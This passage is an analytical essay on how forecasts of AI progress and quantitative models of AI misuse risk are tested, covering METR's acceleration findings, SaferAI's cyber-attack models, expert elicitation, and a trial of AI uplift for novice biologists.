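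OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The question is useful because people may find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than to estimate the uplift directly. The result understates AI's total effect, though, because it compares the latest AI with an older one rather than with no AI.

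Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it didn't rule out experiment compute as a cause. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast according to a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which would leave a factor of about 1.5 for other causes to explain. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, but argues that a company should have an incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

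Another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing companies. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted the same technique later, its acceleration is a one-time improvement that won't necessarily lead to further acceleration. Cotra's summary of METR's report partly answers this argument. METR accepts that a mixture of causes may have started the acceleration and attributes most of its continuation to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

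METR's data also fit more than one growth curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fitted them quite well. For example, scores on METR's line rise by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. A jump of 4 points followed by growth of 25 points a year reaches the same level after twelve months, but reaches higher scores later than METR's line does. Mowshowitz replies that the case for a jump alone rests on public models and fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and faster growth.

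This is another case of nonuniqueness, but here more data could settle much of the question. The pace should keep increasing as the models improve if AI is driving the acceleration, but it should level off if the cause was a new training method or a larger supply of computing power.

### An update or a forced fit

Discarding runs that contradict an observation is a standard Bayesian method. The modellers publish a range of possible worlds with probabilities, then drop those that observations rule out and reweight the rest. Steele and Werndl would not object to using METR's estimate both to select parameter values and to judge the model. Keeping the August dates after an observation that was so improbable under the model would have been worse.

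Oreskes and colleagues' objection still limits what the result can show. Every surviving run matches the speedup of 1.7 because the modellers discarded the runs that didn't, so the match is "forced empirical adequacy" and can't confirm the model. Only the original forecast could count as a test, and the model failed it. To their credit, the modellers reported the failure plainly, something Oreskes and colleagues had never seen a paper do.

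A more technical weakness of the filtering is that it treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly, although METR's range was wide. Suppose the model makes a speedup of 1.3 ten times as probable as one of 1.7, and METR was three times as likely to report what it did if the true speedup was 1.7 than if it was 1.3. The odds still favour 1.3 by more than three to one, so a modeller who trusts the simulation should doubt the measurement somewhat. The February 2027 figure comes from rejecting the model's odds on the speedup while keeping its dynamics, but a modeller who distrusts the simulation enough to accept 1.7 has less reason to believe its account of what happens next.

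So the update is reasonable, but the filtered model adds little to the evidence that prompted it. The simpler extrapolations give some support for dates in 2027 and 2028, but they are not independent confirmation, because they mostly use the same recent data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. The model assumes that an AI that automates this research will soon outdo experts in fields where data are harder to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't show that.

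### Two models built differently

Epoch AI's GATE, published in March 2025, simulates the whole economy. In the model, investment buys computing power, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computing power. Epoch AI tested it mainly by changing its assumptions, for example by making it harder for workers to change jobs or making investors unsure how much compute full automation requires. These tests show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, but they don't compare the model with a real economy.

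One of GATE's outputs could be checked almost immediately, and it was far too high. Under the default assumptions, society should already have been investing trillions of dollars a year in AI, but companies were spending hundreds of billions. GATE assumes that investors foresee how valuable automation will be. Real investors may not have foreseen it, or the value may be smaller than the model implies, and we can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Epoch AI presents GATE as a tool for exploring how automation might unfold and warns against treating its numbers as precise forecasts. Its more dramatic results, such as very rapid economic growth, concern a level of automation that hasn't been reached.

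Cotra's biological anchors model dates from 2020, so it has a longer record. Cotra used it to estimate when somebody could afford enough computing power to train an AI that would transform the economy. She estimated the computation required from six comparisons with biology. One started from the computation a human brain performs in about 30 years of life, roughly 10²⁴ operations, and another from all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Nobody could test which comparison was relevant, so Cotra gave each a weight. The resulting median date was about 2050.

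The rest of the model used ordinary trends, which people can check separately. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, which was the right order of magnitude. But algorithms improved much faster than Cotra forecast. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computing power needed to a quarter, while halving every eight months reduces it to less than a hundredth.

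Cotra moved the median to about 2040 in 2022, and in November 2026 wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implied superintelligence within a year. Events can't strictly refute the 2050 forecast until that date, but they have refuted one of its inputs. That input could be checked separately because the biological anchors model keeps its inputs apart, much as Hausfather and colleagues could separate forcing from a climate model's response to it. The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model makes that separation harder.

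Forecasters who used no simulation mostly underestimated AI progress, as Cotra did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that their predictions for the next six months would have done well if given six to 18 months. Progress has run at 65 to 90% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, which is a good result compared with these other forecasts. The scenario did much better than the group's more sophisticated model did on the speedup of research. A rule of thumb for discounting company leaders' predictions would have done about as well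 as the scenario.

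## Models that estimate the risk of harm from AI

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when a capability will arrive, but regulators also want to know how much harm it could do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

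AI companies mostly test their systems for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a system crosses a threshold. These tests don't measure the harm or how much the safeguards reduce it. Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate both. Modellers divide the path from an attacker to the harm into steps, give each step a probability or a rate, and combine the steps by Monte Carlo sampling.

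### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals send companies fake invoices. An attack succeeds if an employee opens the message, the company accepts the new bank details and the bank lets the payment through. All the numbers here are invented:

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 5 to 80 | 55% |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 50 to 200 | 14% |
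| Employee opens the message | 50% | 40 to 62.5% | 1% |
| Company accepts the details | 20% | 10 to 40% | 14% |
| Bank lets the payment through | 50% | 40 to 62.5% | 1% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 | 14% |

Multiplying the central values gives $10 million a year. If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve and the inputs are independent, the 90% range for the total is $1.6 million to $64 million. The average of the simulated runs is about $19 million because a few very large losses pull it up.

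A 10% change in any input changes the result by 10%, so the input with the widest range contributes most to the uncertainty. Learning the exact number of criminal groups would narrow the range to between $2.9 million and $35 million. Learning the exact rate at which employees open such messages would barely narrow it, although that rate is much easier to test.

The assumption that the inputs are independent matters even more. If all the inputs were high together or low together, the range would run from $200,000 to $500 million. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the correlations is laborious because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

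### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the first detailed sets of models that estimate the risk of harm from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. It estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of success for each tactic the attack requires, out of the 14 in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

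The models start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by groups of about ten criminals, the baseline assumes 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives expected damage of about $100 million a year.

Some of these inputs come from long chains of assumptions. To estimate 10 groups, the modellers assumed there were 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers. They multiplied this number by the shares that are groups of the right size (about 30%), attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and break in through a software flaw (29%). Their 90% range is 1 to 40 groups.

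They also compared the baseline with actual ransom payments. Its ransoms come to about $600 million a year when scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they assumed were in the business, and victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. This is some evidence that the baseline has the right order of magnitude. But the scaling assumes that everyone earns about the same, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

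### From a benchmark score to a probability

The modellers then use two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws), to estimate how AI changes each factor. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain how they question experts. They describe a task from a benchmark and ask the expert to imagine an AI system that can solve it but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a certain type of malware.

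For the cyber models, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 such estimates. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. Each simulation run takes all its factor estimates from one expert, which preserves some of the correlation between the factors.

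Because this process is slow and expensive, the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware at smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups covered, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the AI's did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

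The AI's ranges were also wide. For attackers with the best AI of October 2025, it estimated the most likely chance of breaking into a company's network at 66%, with a 90% range of 18 to 93%. For attackers with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the most likely value was 77%, with a range of 25 to 92%.

### Results and stated limits

AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and reduced it in two, state espionage and ransomware at large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. The second reason is an artefact of the method. In the invented example, narrowing the range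 for criminal groups from 5–80 to 10–40 lowers the average loss from $19 million to $14.5 million, even though every central value stays the same.

The modellers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so data on success rates are scarce. The models leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, and the modellers used Cybench for ransom negotiations, partly because it has cryptography puzzles. The models don't treat rare, extremely damaging attacks separately, although these could account for much of the expected harm.

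In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of this work on the forum LessWrong, a critic guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling the steps. The reply conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* took the direct approach, asking experts how likely a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage was in 2026. Their median probability roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. Direct questions avoid the errors of multiplying many guesses, but they reveal less about why experts disagree.

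### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

Murray and colleagues hope that AI will follow nuclear power, where regulators moved from qualitative judgements to probabilistic risk assessment. The first large-scale assessment of this kind was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through the safety systems that might stop it.

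Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if both its pumps fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a flood that disables both pumps also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the risk more than tenfold, even if the engineers had tested each pump accurately.

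The method suits reactors better than AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump fails, but no comparable list exists for general-purpose AI. Pumps also don't adapt to safety measures, whereas Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attackers do, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete. Using expert judgement departs less from nuclear practice. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on it.

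Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to solve the first problem by searching for hazards systematically. Analysts go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace paths from these to harm. SaferAI instead selects a few representative attacks, which keeps the work manageable but leaves out many others.

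Wisakanto and colleagues also put likelihood and severity into broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, instead of estimating precise probabilities. This suits the quality of the evidence. Even with independent inputs, the top of the 90% range in the invented example was about 40 times the bottom. But a safeguard could halve a risk without moving it into a lower band, so the bands are less useful for comparing safeguards.

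### What modellers can check

The calculations in these models are easy to verify. The exact answer for the invented example is $19 million, so a tester can check whether the simulation's average approaches it. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error would typically be about 0.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

Checking the inputs is harder. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, having secretly falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. This resembles Salari and Knupp's blind test of computer code, but is much smaller. It shows only that the expert noticed values that seemed wrong, since nobody knew the true ones.

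Researchers can rarely compare a whole model with outcomes, because the catastrophes that matter most haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues observe that waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence. If one model puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without one favour the second model by only about 1.1 to 1. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend testing parts of a model, for example with randomised trials.

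### A trial with 153 novices

Many people worry that AI could help someone without training to make a dangerous virus. A model of this risk needs an estimate of how much AI improves a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured this effect.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know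 who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. AI may have helped with parts of the work. When growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6.

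In a companion study to the trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. That forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were only four. Risk models that depend on similar judgements could have similar errors. The forecasters may still have been right about the relative effect. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people completed the tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

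The result applies to novices who used AI from mid-2025 after four hours of training in how to use it. AI companies have since released much more capable systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also covered only part of the path to harm. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process, and the trial could not show how many people would attempt it.

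### Counting exploited software flaws

Cyber attacks happen constantly, so cyber models are easier to compare with outcomes. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses barely change, there is good reason to review the model. Records of software flaws provide a quicker check on part of the path from AI to harm.

The security firm VulnCheck found evidence that attackers began exploiting 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). These figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were published. A modeller who assumed the ratio would stay at 1.9% would have predicted about 670 exploited flaws, 36% too many. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and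 2025 (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*).

Software flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than other flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI had so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which suggests that attackers are getting faster.

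These records are a weak test of SaferAI's ransomware model because they count flaws, while the model predicts attacks and losses. Criminals can use one flaw against thousands of companies, so AI could double the number of attacks through known flaws without changing VulnCheck's count. The count also omits exploitation that nobody has noticed.

Evidence about individual steps of an attack would be more useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches criminals' AI-assisted attacks to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which SaferAI also uses. This can show at which steps attackers use AI, but estimating how much it helps them requires success rates with and without it.

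Modellers also have to keep the capability inputs up to date. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

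### Whether to publish the numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they disagree and correct the estimates. In their ransomware baseline, one of three estimates of yearly attempts starts from three or four successful attacks per person. With a 10% success rate and ten people in a group, that gives about 350 attempts per group. But some of the evidence counts attacks per affiliate, and the modellers define an affiliate as the whole group. If the figure of three or four applies to a group, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts. The modellers settled on 200 attempts per group, relying more on an estimate of how many attacks a group could manage. Readers could not have found this problem if the modellers had published only a verbal rating such as "high risk" instead of their working.

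The case against publishing is that precise figures can make guesses look like measurements. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that adding detail to a model would give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Readers may also treat the combined risk from a few scenarios as the total risk, when it is closer to a lower bound. The flood forecasts for Grand Forks showed that people can remember a number without its caveats.

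Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may still be useful for ranking safeguards even if their estimates of total damage differ. This is reasonable, but agreement on a ranking can be weak evidence. In any model that multiplies its inputs, halving the number of attempts halves the damage, whatever the other inputs are. Two such models will both rank this above cutting the loss per attack by a quarter, even if both have the wrong total. The ranking is useful only if there is separate evidence that the safeguards would have those effects.

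The benefits of publishing risk estimates outweigh the risk of false precision if the modellers also publish the range, sources and reasons for each estimate. Companies and regulators can then use the models to find weak assumptions and decide what to test next. Using the models to certify that an AI system is safe enough to release would require much stronger evidence, under the engineering rule that riskier decisions need more evidence.

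Some details could help attackers, so participants in the workshop favoured publishing the general findings and giving sensitive scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. Most outsiders would then be unable to find mistakes like the one about affiliates. Independent evaluators with full access would have to look for them, and the participants wanted these evaluators to have no other business with the developers they audit.
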